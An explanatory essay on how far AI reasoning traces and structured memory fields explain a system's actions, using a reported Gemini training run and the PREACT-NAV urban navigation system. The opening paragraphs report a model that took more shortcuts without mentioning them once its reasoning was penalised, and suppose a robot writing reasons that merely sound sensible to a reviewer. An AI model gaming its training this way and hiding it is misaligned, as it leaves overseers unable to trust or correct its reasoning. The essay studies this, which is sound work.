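Training a model's written reasoning can also hide behaviour that the reasoning used to reveal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without being mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

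Gemini isn't a robot's planner, and the critic used by Foutter and colleagues compares the reasoning with the images and the path instead of penalising certain statements. But a robot's training could create similar pressure if it rewarded reasons that sound sensible to a reviewer. The robot at the classroom door might learn to write that it had seen a second exit, regardless of why it had entered the room.

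### Reasons in named fields

A robot can also keep its reasons in a fixed form. Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation*, describe PREACT-NAV, a system for finding a destination in a city from a description of what it looks like. It keeps its current subgoal in four fields:

| Field | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What to accomplish next | Reach the middle of the block to see the shops on the left |
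| Visual cues | Landmarks and signs of progress | The shop fronts become clearer |
| Open question | Something still unknown about the route | Does the pavement continue? |
| Status | Active, achieved or contradicted | Active |

An existing navigation policy proposes each movement. A vision-language model then reviews the proposal using the four fields, recent experience and the current view. If it can't decide, it can call another program to generate a short video of what the robot would see after the movement. The model then accepts the movement or suggests a different one. After the robot moves, the model compares the new view with its prediction and updates the fields.

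On 4,634 recorded routes in the main test, the policy alone reached the destination 77.8% of the time and the full system 83.4%. These tests used recorded images instead of a robot walking through a city. After each decision, the program moved the simulated robot to the nearest recorded position and showed it the image taken there.

The system comes close to Stein's criteria in some respects. A person can understand the objective, the reviewer can consider a predicted outcome before the robot moves, and there are only four fields to read. The open question also shows the robot's uncertainty, which a sentence like "Nudge left due to the stopped truck" does not. But the predicted outcome is a video, and the system has no probability or cost that a person could use to check the choice.

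The fields also control only part of the decision. The policy that proposes the movements receives the final destination but not the four fields. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong with a proposal, or can't reach a verdict, the robot carries it out. So the true answer to "Why did you turn left?" may be that the policy proposed the turn and the reviewer had no objection, and the fields can't explain why the policy proposed it.

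Xie and colleagues found that both the memory updates and the predicted views improved navigation, so what the system stores affects where the robot goes. But the memory also records earlier movements, so the improvement can't be credited to the four fields alone. A more direct test would be to overwrite the objective, for example with "see the shops on the right", and check whether the robot turns right.
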